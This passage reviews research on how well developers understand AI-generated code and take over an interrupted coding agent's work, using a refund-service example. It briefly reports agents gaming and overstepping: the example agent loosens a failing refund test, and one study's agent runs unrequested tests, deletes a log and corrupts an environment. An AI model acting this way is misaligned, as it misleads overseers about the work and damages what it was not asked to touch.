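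Even on narrow questions, the experiments often contradict one another. In *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"*, Chin and Holmes (2026) looked for reasons. In one of their examples, an experiment found that comments made code seem more readable without improving comprehension, and a replication found the reverse. They measured 604,000 methods from 49 large open-source projects in five programming languages and found that longer methods tended to contain more names, calls to other code and possible paths.

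Length can therefore be a confounder, a hidden factor whose effect is credited to something else. When people struggle with code that has many branches, the cause may be its length. Many researchers avoid this problem by choosing snippets of similar length, but then they can't find out how comprehension changes as code grows, which someone facing a 240-line diff would like to know.

Small samples make the problem worse. None of the earlier studies that Chin and Holmes compared showed a participant more than 16 pieces of code. Short Java methods in their data averaged 235 characters, and the average of a random sample of 16 would typically be off by about 43. Java methods of all lengths averaged 450 characters, with a typical error of 134. Two teams studying the same question could easily pick rather different code and get different answers.

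Chin and Holmes didn't observe anyone reading code. They assume that someone understood the code because it passed review in active projects, but reviewers may approve code they don't fully understand. Their finding about length doesn't depend on that assumption, since it concerns only the code. It shows that length could have distorted the earlier results, but not that it did.

They also found that comments are more common in longer and more complex methods, and that even among methods of equal length, the commented ones are more complex. They think this explains why comments sometimes seem useless or harmful. The explanation works for studies that compare different pieces of code, but not for experiments that show people the same code with and without comments, so some of the contradictions remain.

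Time is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Chin and Holmes cite work in which professionals took longer than students to understand code but performed better, and other studies that found no relation between time and correctness. A successor who says after ten minutes that they understand the refund change may have understood it quickly or may have stopped too soon.

Laboratory experiments are most useful for comparisons, such as whether people find more faults in one version of some code than in another. Neither these experiments nor recordings of developers working on projects they know can be used to measure how many hours a takeover takes. To estimate that for the refund service, researchers would have to give professionals the half-finished change in a system they had never seen, let them use their normal tools, and time them until the service could crash at any step without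 losing a refund or paying it twice.

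## Experiments on how well people understand code made with AI

Several recent experiments test how well people understand code that an AI wrote for them, usually within an hour after it was written. In none of them does anyone take over a half-finished change to a large system, but one includes code that the participants had never seen, and in two, people have to continue with little or no AI help. The results give some idea of how much a supervisor knows about code after prompting for it, and how much less someone seeing it for the first time knows.

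### Planted faults in written, generated and unseen code

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 students, academic staff and professional developers three small Java problems: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different kinds of customer. Each solution was a single method. Every participant solved one problem without AI, solved another with the help of an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition so that an easy problem wouldn't favor one condition.

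Participants believed the study was about code quality and speed. They learned that they would have to look for faults only after they had finished programming. The experimenter had put four faults into each of the participant's own two solutions and five into a ready-made solution to the third problem. Participants could see the code and the task description, but they couldn't run the code or look anything up.

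| Code | Planted faults found | Markings that were wrong | Modelled time per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2.4% | 32.5 seconds |
| Made with the AI chat | 80% | 3.4% | 41.6 seconds |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 12.7% | 87.2 seconds |

In a statistical model that allows for differences between problems and between participants, people took 2.7 times as long to find a fault in unseen code as in code they had written, or 168% longer. (The paper has this as 268%, with the conditions reversed.) Generated code took only 28% longer than self-written code, and that difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). On this measure, someone who has prompted for a short piece of code and fitted it into place is much closer to someone who wrote it than to someone who has never seen it.

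The extra fault in the unseen code makes the percentages harder to compare. Participants correctly marked 124 of 140 faults in self-written code, 112 of 140 in generated code and 117 of 175 in unseen code. They found slightly more faults in the unseen code than in the generated code, but a smaller share of the total. Anyone who guessed that each solution had four faults, and stopped after finding four, could score at most 80% on the unseen one.

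The times and the wrong markings are better evidence. More faults in the code should have made each one quicker to find, yet people were much slower. They also marked 17 correct places in the unseen code as faulty, compared with 4 in the generated code and 3 in their own. In a takeover, a person who mistakes a correct line for a fault may "repair" it and break working code.

The AI chat saved time overall. Participants took an average of 14 and a half minutes to program with it and nearly 25 without it, and they later spent only 30 seconds longer looking for faults in the generated code. However, they missed 28 faults in the generated code, compared with 16 in the code they had written. For a task this small, people's weaker understanding of the generated code led mainly to more missed faults.

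### How much of the advantage was memory

Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. Memory helps in this experiment because a planted fault changes a line that the participant had already seen in its correct form. It wouldn't help with a mistake the AI made itself. The agent wrote the refund code to pay first and record afterwards, so a supervisor who remembers the code perfectly remembers it in that mistaken order. The experiment therefore probably overstates a supervisor's advantage in finding an agent's own faults.

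Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have partly measured recall, but they point out that people who rated their understanding of a solution higher also found its faults faster, taking about 20% less time for each step on a five-point scale. Five participants also said that making errors while programming had taught them where the code was likely to go wrong, which is knowledge that would help with an agent's mistakes.

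How people used the chat also seemed to matter. Those who kept more of the chat's lines took longer to find faults in the result, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so these links are tentative and need further testing.

Participants also did not make up for their weaker understanding by checking generated code more. Screen recordings showed 27 of the 35 running the test suite on generated code and 25 running it on code they had written themselves. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them was satisfied once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

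### Building a game with a coding agent

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could edit files, unlike the chat in that experiment. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

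Half the students worked with an agent that edited their code, showed them the changes as a diff to accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers adapted the interface from a platform they describe in another paper, *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where five experienced users of AI coding tools rated it as similar to commercial products.

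The students had 50 minutes to build the game. They then answered up to 12 questions about their own code without being able to open it, though some questions showed them a snippet. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colored symbols and a reset button. Both groups had only the chatbot for this last task, and 16% of the students said they had expected it.

The agent group built the game faster and met more of the requirements, but understood the code less well. Its average comprehension score was lower overall by more than 0.8 times the typical spread of individual scores (a Cohen's d above 0.8), which researchers conventionally call a large difference. The gap depended heavily on the type of question.

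| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The biggest gap was in recognizing one's own code, where the agent group scored close to the 50% that guessing between two snippets would give. This question matters least for a takeover, because a successor has the code open and doesn't need to recognize it. Knowing what a piece of code is for is more useful, and the agent group was also well behind on that, even with the snippet in front of them.

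The last row is the most interesting because people use a mental model to predict the effect of a change, and the groups scored equally on that. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves even if they don't learn the code. The scores of about 75% count against the first explanation because they leave plenty of room for improvement. With so few students, though, the study could have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points.

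The agent group also had more code to understand. Its main program files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, partly because the agent group had completed more of the game. Length may therefore explain some of the gap in comprehension, as Chin and Holmes warned about older experiments. However, Balepur and colleagues found little relationship between how much of the game students had completed and their comprehension scores.

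### Better starting code, weaker understanding

Although the agent group understood much less, they did about as well as the chatbot group when they had to extend the game without the agent. To find out why, Balepur and colleagues used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. They summarized the results in a model in which using the agent affects the extension score in two ways.

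The agent group began the extension with a more complete game, and students with more complete games met more of the new requirements. In the model, this raised the agent group's result by about 18 percentage points. But the agent group also understood the code less well, and students who understood less met fewer of the new requirements, which lowered the group's result by about 20 points. With a small remaining effect that neither factor explains, the total is 4 points in the agent group's favor, with a margin of error from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

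This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned students to the agent or the chatbot, but couldn't randomly assign how good their code was or how well they understood it. Students who understood their code may have extended it well simply because they were better programmers. The statistical model adjusts for ability using a 12-question quiz that students took at the start, but the quiz is only a rough measure.

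If the explanation is right, taking over an agent's work can be reasonable even for someone who understands little of it. Someone who takes over the refund change starts with 41 of 43 tests passing and may get to 43 sooner than someone who starts from nothing. But the extension task rewarded new features that visibly worked and wasn't designed to test whether students noticed hidden faults already in their code. The equal scores are therefore little evidence of whether the person taking over would notice that the service can still pay twice after a crash.

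Students with better quiz scores built better games in the chatbot group, but nearly everyone in the agent group built a good game, whatever their score. In both groups, students with better scores understood their code better. A team choosing who should take over therefore can't tell from working results alone which agent users could explain their code.

### How the students prompted and reviewed

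Students who reviewed the agent's work more closely understood it better. Those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. Those who accepted everything with one button averaged 66%, and those who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The groups overlap, because the same student could do all three, and only seven students ever accepted files individually. Those seven also had higher quiz scores, but the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for this.

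Even the students who accepted individual files scored lower than the chatbot group, which averaged about 84% across the four question types. Closer review may help, but in this experiment it was less effective than writing the code.

In 79% of prompts, students simply copied the task's requirements. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65% on comprehension. The nine who sometimes described the change in terms of code, for example by naming the element that should display a message, averaged 74%. The two groups had similar quiz scores. Six students asked the agent to explain the code and averaged only 64%, but they may have asked because they were already lost.

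The students knew that they understood less when they used the agent, and most still preferred it. Their ratings of their own understanding matched their test scores fairly well, as in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues. A supervisor who feels unsure about an agent's change should probably take that feeling seriously. Feeling confident is a less reliable guide, since Krüger and Hebig's developers lowered their ratings once they started to reflect.

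### Adding to an existing system

Taking over a task usually means changing an existing system, and the two experiments on such systems found no clear loss of understanding. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features to an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines. The students added one without AI and then the other with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor and answers questions in a chat.

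With Copilot, students finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). The comprehension questions covered the surrounding application, including which file to edit to add an error message and how its functions worked together.

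Every student used Copilot on the second task, when they already knew the application from the first, so their scores should have gone up. Qiao and colleagues note that they didn't. Copilot may have kept the students from learning more, or they may have been tired by the end of the nearly two-hour session, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Passing tests was a poor guide to understanding. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. The half of the group with higher comprehension scores looked back at the code an average of 10.8 times after writing or inserting some, compared with 2.3 times for the other half. They also spent much less time reading Copilot's replies. Looking back at the code may improve understanding, or people who already understand the code may get more out of looking back.

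*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used a larger system, an online shop with 247 files. It asked 21 students to add user registration, 11 with ChatGPT and 10 without. The students then drew a diagram of the system and answered questions about it. Those with AI scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those without scored 0.62. The sample was so small that a difference of 0.2 in either direction could have gone undetected. The gap that Balepur and colleagues found is within that range, so the two results may not conflict.

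Next, the students had to add a login feature without AI or the web. It resembled the registration feature, so understanding the earlier work would have helped. Only three students succeeded, one from the AI group and two from the other group. The task was evidently too hard for most of them, so the result is weak evidence of how using AI had affected their ability to continue the work.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that people differed greatly even though the averages were similar. They sorted the students into three types by how much they relied on AI. The eight "AI-steered" students, who left the planning and the code to AI or were stuck without it, averaged 0.36 in comprehension. The ten "understanding-gated" students, who figured out the system and made a plan themselves but needed help to carry it out, averaged 0.76. The three "self-sufficient" students averaged 0.73 and were the only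 ones to complete the login feature.

This evidence that reliance on AI goes with poor understanding is weaker than it looks, because the argument is partly circular. The researchers used the students' diagrams and comprehension answers to sort them into types, so the types were bound to differ in comprehension. The sorting also included students who had no AI in the experiment. The AI-steered students' results on the registration task are more convincing. Four of the five who had ChatGPT completed it, and none of the three without it did.

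### Learning a library and reading as a beginner

Someone who takes over code may also have to learn the tools it uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help hinders this learning. According to Anthropic, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants built two features with Trio, some with AI help and others without, and then took a quiz.

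The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, with a Cohen's d of 0.74, and wasn't significantly faster. The abstract reports weaker conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the participants who left the work to the AI had the lowest scores. Anthropic says those who did well used it to build understanding, for instance by asking for explanations.

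*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds two reasons for caution. First, participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Second, Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people and found a contrary result, that access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In that experiment, too, the people who asked for explanations gained most. AI help doesn't necessarily prevent learning, but people who use it only to get the work done seem to learn less.

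Beginners can find even short pieces of AI-written code hard to read. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had completed one programming course. The students read a description of what a function should do and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read code that an AI had written for the problem and predicted what that code would output. They got all three predictions right 59% of the time from the description and 32.5% of the time from the code.

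The students did worse when the code was faulty, although the researchers had warned them that it might be. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code produced something else. They seem to have assumed that the code did what it was supposed to. The Python features that confused these students wouldn't confuse an experienced engineer, but the engineer could still make the same assumption about the refund change.

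This experiment had no human-written code for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI-written code is harder to read. Some of the difficulty came from compact expressions that are normal in professional Python but that the course hadn't taught.

### Where the results agree and clash

People got more done with AI in most of these experiments, but AI did not improve their understanding of the code in any of the experiments on programming tasks. Oertel and colleagues, Balepur and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin found that people understood less when they used AI, while Qiao and colleagues and Alakmeh and colleagues found no clear difference.

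Sample size partly explains why the results vary. The experiments that found no clear difference had 15 and 21 participants, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The questions also differed. Some researchers asked about the code that participants had just produced, which gave an obvious advantage to those who had written it themselves. Others asked about an existing system, most of which no participant had written, and everyone had to read at least some of it to find where the change belonged.

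If that explanation is right, a supervisor who knows the refund service well may lose little of that knowledge by using an agent. But the supervisor is likely to lack knowledge of the 240 new lines, especially the reasons for them. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarizes a 69-person experiment in which AI use clearly reduced correct answers only on open questions, such as why participants had implemented something a particular way.

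### Small tasks, students and older models

Most of the participants were students, and professionals would presumably find more faults in every kind of code. Skill helped in the experiments that measured it, but more years of work did not always help. Oertel and colleagues found that, among their participants, each additional year of professional experience was associated with slightly slower fault-finding after controlling for skill.

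Motivation may matter more. In the experiments on planted faults and on the game, participants didn't know that they would have to understand the code later. Oertel and colleagues cite research by Grinschgl and others in which people who handed mental work to a tool remembered less. That loss almost disappeared when people had to use the tool but knew a memory test was coming. A supervisor who expects to maintain the refund service may therefore pay more attention than the participants in the code experiments did.

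Because the tasks were small, the measured loss is probably smaller than it would be at work. It is easy to read one generated method before submitting it, but much harder to read everything an agent changes in an afternoon. Three participants in the planted-fault experiment saw little or no difference in their understanding of such small pieces of code, but expected the difference to grow with the size of the task.

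The models were also far weaker than current ones, and it isn't clear how that affects the results. In all ten of the researchers' trials, the model behind the AI chat failed to solve the grade problem on its first attempt. Participants who used it for that problem had to work out what was wrong, and probably learned something about the code by doing so. A current agent would solve the problem at once, so participants would have less reason to read its answer. But better models may also write code that is closer to what people expect, and so easier to follow.

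### How close the unseen code comes to a cold takeover

The unseen code in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest in this research to what a cold reader faces. The result for this code depends less on the model than the other results do, because the reader starts with no knowledge of the code whichever AI wrote it. An AI had written two of the three unseen solutions, so the result doesn't compare human and AI authors. One participant who found the unseen code easier to follow wrongly credited a human author.

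But these methods were finished, and each had worked until the experimenter altered it. An interrupted agent leaves some parts wrong and others merely missing, and the reader has to tell which is which. The experiment did not require that judgment. For example, if the refund code has no step for checking on pending refunds, the agent may have overlooked the need for one or may have been about to write it.

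The participants also had advantages that a cold reader often lacks. They had an exact description of what the code should do, they knew it contained faults, and their only job was to find them. Each fault was a small change within one method, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The refund fault, by contrast, is that two steps are in the wrong order.

The experiment was harder than real work in one respect, because participants couldn't run the code. Running it quickly reveals many small errors, including some of those the experimenter planted. But to find faults that no existing test exposes, someone new to the code still depends largely on reading and reasoning. Participants, who could do only that, missed a third of the faults in a single method.

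## Whether supervising an agent prepares a person to take over

In the planted-fault experiment, people found faults in code they had made with an AI chat almost as well as in code they had written alone. But they had integrated the chat's code themselves, which a coding agent would do for them. When an agent stops, its supervisor knows what they asked for and has seen some of what happened. They may have a usable mental model of the change or be little better off than someone reading the code for the first time, depending largely on what they looked at while the agent worked.

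### Operators who only watch

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who automate an industrial process leave its operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Monitoring gives the operator little of the knowledge that taking over requires. People who run a plant by hand remember the predictions and decisions they have made about it, not the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has only been monitoring has to act on very little information when first taking over.

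Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, the operator can't check each one and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

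Endsley and Kiris (1995) described the difficulty of taking over from automation as the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". It involves losing situation awareness, which is an up-to-date grasp of what a system is doing and what that means. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) draw on that work in *The Vibe Paradox* to argue that people who supervise automation must rebuild their understanding of the system before they can judge it. A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), divided a control task between person and computer in various ways. People recovered less well from an automation failure when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. This suggests that developers who plan a change carefully but leave all the coding to an agent may also find it harder to take over.

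### Code can usually wait

A half-finished software change can usually wait, which is its biggest difference from a chemical plant. Bainbridge's hardest cases are processes that nobody can simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight. An unmerged refund change can sit for days, so the supervisor can spend half an hour, or an afternoon, working out what the agent did before changing anything. If the faulty code is already live and refunding customers twice, the supervisor has less time, though the shop could suspend refunds.

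But pausing an agent doesn't undo everything it has done. Kumar and colleagues saw an agent run tests nobody had requested and delete the test log the developer was reading. Another developer had to abandon an issue after the agent ran a long series of commands that corrupted the programming environment.

Research on watching for rare events doesn't fit coding agents very well either, because agents still make plenty of mistakes for their supervisors to correct. It may fit better as agents improve. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice.

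Bainbridge's account of what operators remember applies directly to code. If the agent decided to make the payment before recording it, the supervisor has no decision of their own to recall. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and the agent did something similar when it loosened the refund test. A supervisor who approves an agent's requests out of habit is like an operator who fills in the log without noticing the numbers.

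### Checking the app instead of the code

Schutz and colleagues recorded the screens and brain activity of 11 students with development experience. Each student completed two 20-minute sessions, one with GitHub Copilot Chat, which proposed changes for them to apply, and one with the Cursor agent, which edited the files itself. Students worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar web application for speedgolf tournaments in the other.

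The researchers divided the sessions into cycles. A cycle covers everything the student checked between one visit to the prompt box and the next.

| What students looked at | Cycles with Copilot Chat | Cycles with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, in the unfamiliar application | 62% | 34% |
| Code, in their own project | 73% | 29% |
| The running app, in either project | 47% | 83% |

In the most common cycle with the agent, 28% of all cycles, students went straight from the prompt to the running app without looking at the code or the agent's account of its changes. Their prompts changed too. Of the 29 they gave the agent on their own projects, none asked how the code worked or where new code should go, and 90% were about the app.

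Part of this difference comes from the tools. A student had to open the right file to apply Copilot's suggestion, and the researchers counted moving between files as reading code. But for a takeover, it hardly matters why the supervisor didn't read the code. A supervisor who checked the refund service only by running it would see each refund arrive once and find nothing wrong.

Pennington's readers started from the code and worked towards its purpose, whereas students who used the agent seem to have focused on what the app did, often without reading the code. Schutz and colleagues make a similar comparison, but they didn't test anyone's comprehension, so we can only infer that these students would have had trouble taking over.

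### Mental effort, motivation and trust

The brain recordings used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers estimated mental effort by comparing the strength of two kinds of brain wave, one at the front of the head and one further back. On students' own projects, the median of this measure was about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and 2.0 times with Copilot Chat. In the unfamiliar application, it was 1.6 times with the agent and 1.3 times with Copilot Chat. The tools differed most while students were writing prompts and looking at the running app.

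The researchers measured motivation by comparing activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which psychologists use as a sign of whether a person is drawn to an activity or wants to avoid it. Students were close to neutral when they used the agent on both projects, but leaned towards the work when they used Copilot Chat on their own projects. Schutz and colleagues call the difference "interest atrophy" and suggest that people care less about a result when they didn't make the choices that led to it.

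The study is too small to establish either finding. Five students used the agent on their own project and the chat on the unfamiliar one, and six did the reverse, so comparing the two tools on students' own projects means comparing different people. The headset also failed to record a usable signal in two of the five agent sessions on students' own projects, so those figures come from three people. The researchers adjusted the effort measure for each person's resting level but not the motivation measure, although people's left-right balance differs even at rest. They did not test the EEG results statistically. The finding about reading code is firmer, because it compares each student's two sessions, and the difference was large and statistically significant (p = 0.006).

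The result on trust is the weakest. The students rated their trust in AI only once, after both sessions, so the ratings can't show which tool they trusted more. The six who had used the agent on the unfamiliar application reported more trust than the other five, but they may have trusted AI more from the start.

The finding on effort also seems to conflict with an earlier experiment. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students who regularly used Copilot but had never used a coding agent worked with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands. They reported significantly less mental effort with the agent. Both results could be right if an agent makes the whole job easier but the checking more tiring. Chen and colleagues asked for an overall impression, which would include time spent waiting for the agent, while Schutz and colleagues excluded idle time.

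The students in that experiment completed 60% of their tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent, half as much as with Copilot. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). One said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. Another had directed OpenHands but, like someone new to the task, had to ask it whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and if so, why.

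### Attention during planning and execution

Professional engineers can lose track of the code as well. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers, whose experience ranged from under one year to over ten, use the agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated hardest at the planning stage, when they studied the request or checked the files, and three carefully reread the conversation before approving the plan. While Cline wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room. When it had finished, they mainly checked whether the Excel file was right.

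The engineers then answered questions without being able to look at the code. None of them knew how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. The number of functions is a trivial detail, but not knowing what the first one does would matter in a takeover, and careful planning hadn't prevented it. Nobody had told the engineers to expect to maintain the script, and a study of four people and one small task can't show how common such gaps are.

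The engineer who noticed the output was wrong prompted Cline again until it was right. Checking the output first is a sensible way to save effort when a wrong result is easy to see, as it was here.

### How often users interrupt, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Experienced users were also more likely to let it act without asking permission. Newer users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did it in more than 40%. Anthropic thinks newcomers check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

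Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. These last two groups, about one interruption in seven, most resemble takeovers, but these users chose when to take over and presumably felt ready. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself classified the reasons.

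More recent data show that users object far more often than they interrupt. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves.

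A user who objects to an agent's work has noticed a problem but may not have read any code. In the study by Schutz and colleagues, users reported something broken in 42% of their prompts to the agent in the unfamiliar application, and almost all of these prompts described what the app was doing. A supervisor can correct an agent like this for hours without learning that the service makes a payment before recording it.

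Developers in the SWE-chat data also rarely repaired the agent's code by hand. About 59% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in the saved version of the project. Developers discarded about 30% and rewrote only a few percent themselves, while the agents replaced the rest. Some developers may have understood the code but found it quicker to ask for a new version. Still, developers got little practice in these sessions at continuing an agent's work by hand.

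Developers also ask agents to help them understand existing code or behavior. This was the most common specific request in the SWE-chat data, at 18% of prompts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a study by Tang and others of 11,579 sessions with AI coding tools, in which developers left both understanding and checking to the agent. A supervisor who does this may not notice when the agent's explanation is wrong.

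### Planning, small steps and reading each change

Experienced developers may object that they plan the change, give the agent one small piece at a time and read each edit before continuing. Schutz and colleagues cite research by Huang and others in which experienced developers who used agents kept control of design and implementation.

The professional developers in Kumar and colleagues' study paid close attention. When the agent changed code, they followed its work live 95% of the time and read the diff 67% of the time. They stopped it early in only 11% of prompts and usually preferred to have it refine its work. Watching was easier than usual, though, because each developer had only one agent to follow and a researcher had asked them to think aloud.

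The developers who split an issue into parts and gave them to the agent one by one succeeded in 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Those who split issues were also more likely to read the existing code themselves. Developers who wrote some of the code by hand succeeded in 79% of issues, compared with 33% for those who wrote none.

When the agent failed at a whole issue, the developer supervising it had to take over. Before repairing anything, the developer had to work out what the agent had changed and why, including its changes to the tests. Kumar and colleagues saw that these takeovers could be slow. One developer who couldn't finish an issue said the agent "took over" and "created a mess".

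These figures support working in small steps, but they don't prove it causes success. Dividing an issue sensibly requires some understanding of it, so the developers who did this may already have known more. The study also counted an issue as solved when the developer was satisfied enough to submit the change, or would be after some final setup or tests, so a developer who missed the refund fault would have counted as successful.

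Of the three habits, planning probably teaches the supervisor least about the code itself. A supervisor who plans knows the change's purpose and requirements, which someone new to the task may struggle to find out, but the four engineers who planned carefully still knew little about their script. Reading each change teaches the supervisor more, though even the students in the game experiment who accepted changes file by file understood their code less well than those who worked without an agent. Writing part of the code by hand may be the best preparation, because the supervisor then makes some of the decisions.

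These habits are getting harder to keep up. In the SWE-chat data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Most turns are still short enough to follow, with a median of about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more. Someone running four agents at once can't watch each as closely as Kumar's developers watched one.

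A supervisor who gave the agent the refund task in small steps and read each edit would have seen the payment call go in ahead of the record, and could have asked why. A supervisor who only tried out a few refunds knows what the change should do and that it works when nothing crashes, but has to work out the order of the steps as someone new to the code would. Since the code can wait, this second supervisor should do what Bainbridge's operators did before a shift and spend half an hour finding out what state things are in before making any edits.

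## What happens when someone else continues the work

After reading the agent's code, a person taking over has to decide whether to build on it or start over. The choice depends on how hard the code is to continue and how much of the job is left. Researchers have studied both factors, but mostly with finished code or with other agents, rather than people, taking over.

### Developers extending code made with AI help

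The closest experiment with people is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, producing 76 working solutions, 39 with AI help and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution without using AI. The first feature let users search by time and the second by cost, so the new participants had to work in code that their predecessor had just changed.

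People who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for people who inherited code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The finished programs scored almost the same on an automatic measure of code quality, 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10, and in both groups the tests typically covered about 70% of the code.

The groups did differ in how they changed the code. Among people extending AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated method more complicated, compared with 31% of the others. But more of them also simplified such a method (20% versus 9%). Borg and colleagues compared many features of the code, so a few differences like these could appear by chance.

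### What the missing difference means

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to extend. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median times runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the data are compatible with AI-assisted code taking about a fifth longer to extend, which a team would notice. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide how large a difference matters, say 15 minutes, and then find that the whole interval lies within 15 minutes of zero.

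Borg and colleagues wanted 128 participants in the second phase, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which lowered the chance to about 57%, and to 17% for a small effect. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption. From a neutral assumption, it gave a 76% probability that AI help had made habitual AI users' code faster to extend. From a pessimistic one, the probability was below 40%, so the data weren't informative enough to outweigh the starting assumption.

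The times are also noisy. About half of participants worked in more than one sitting, so the researchers mostly relied on those people's own estimates. Many spent a long time setting up the software, and one who took an hour and a half said the code changes probably took less than five minutes. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a solution that passed the tests. Anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the inherited code is missing from the comparison.

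The trial is evidence against a very large penalty for inheriting AI-assisted code, because it had a good chance of detecting one. But even a precise result wouldn't apply directly to an agent's half-finished work. Participants in the first phase used the assistants of late 2024, mainly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A person, usually a professional, decided what to keep. The researchers then discarded every solution that failed the acceptance tests, so they would have discarded the refund change, with its two failing tests, before anyone had to extend it.

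### How long an agent's change takes to repair

In August 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much work a person would need to do on an agent's changes before a project could accept them. It gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to a basic agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

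METR's staff examined 15 of the agent's changes and found none ready to merge. Four passed all the original developers' tests, and METR estimated that these needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, a third of the average human time. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. Most of their problems were outside the main function, but one still had incorrect core logic.

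METR calls these estimates very rough, and nobody made the repairs. The staff judged each change by comparing it with the original developer's finished solution, so the 26-minute estimate probably leaves out much of the time a successor would need to work out what a correct change looks like. The four issues that the agent handled best may also have been easier than average, in which case the repairs would be more than a third of the original work. However, the 1.3 hours comes from people who knew their projects well, and a newcomer would take longer to build the same thing.

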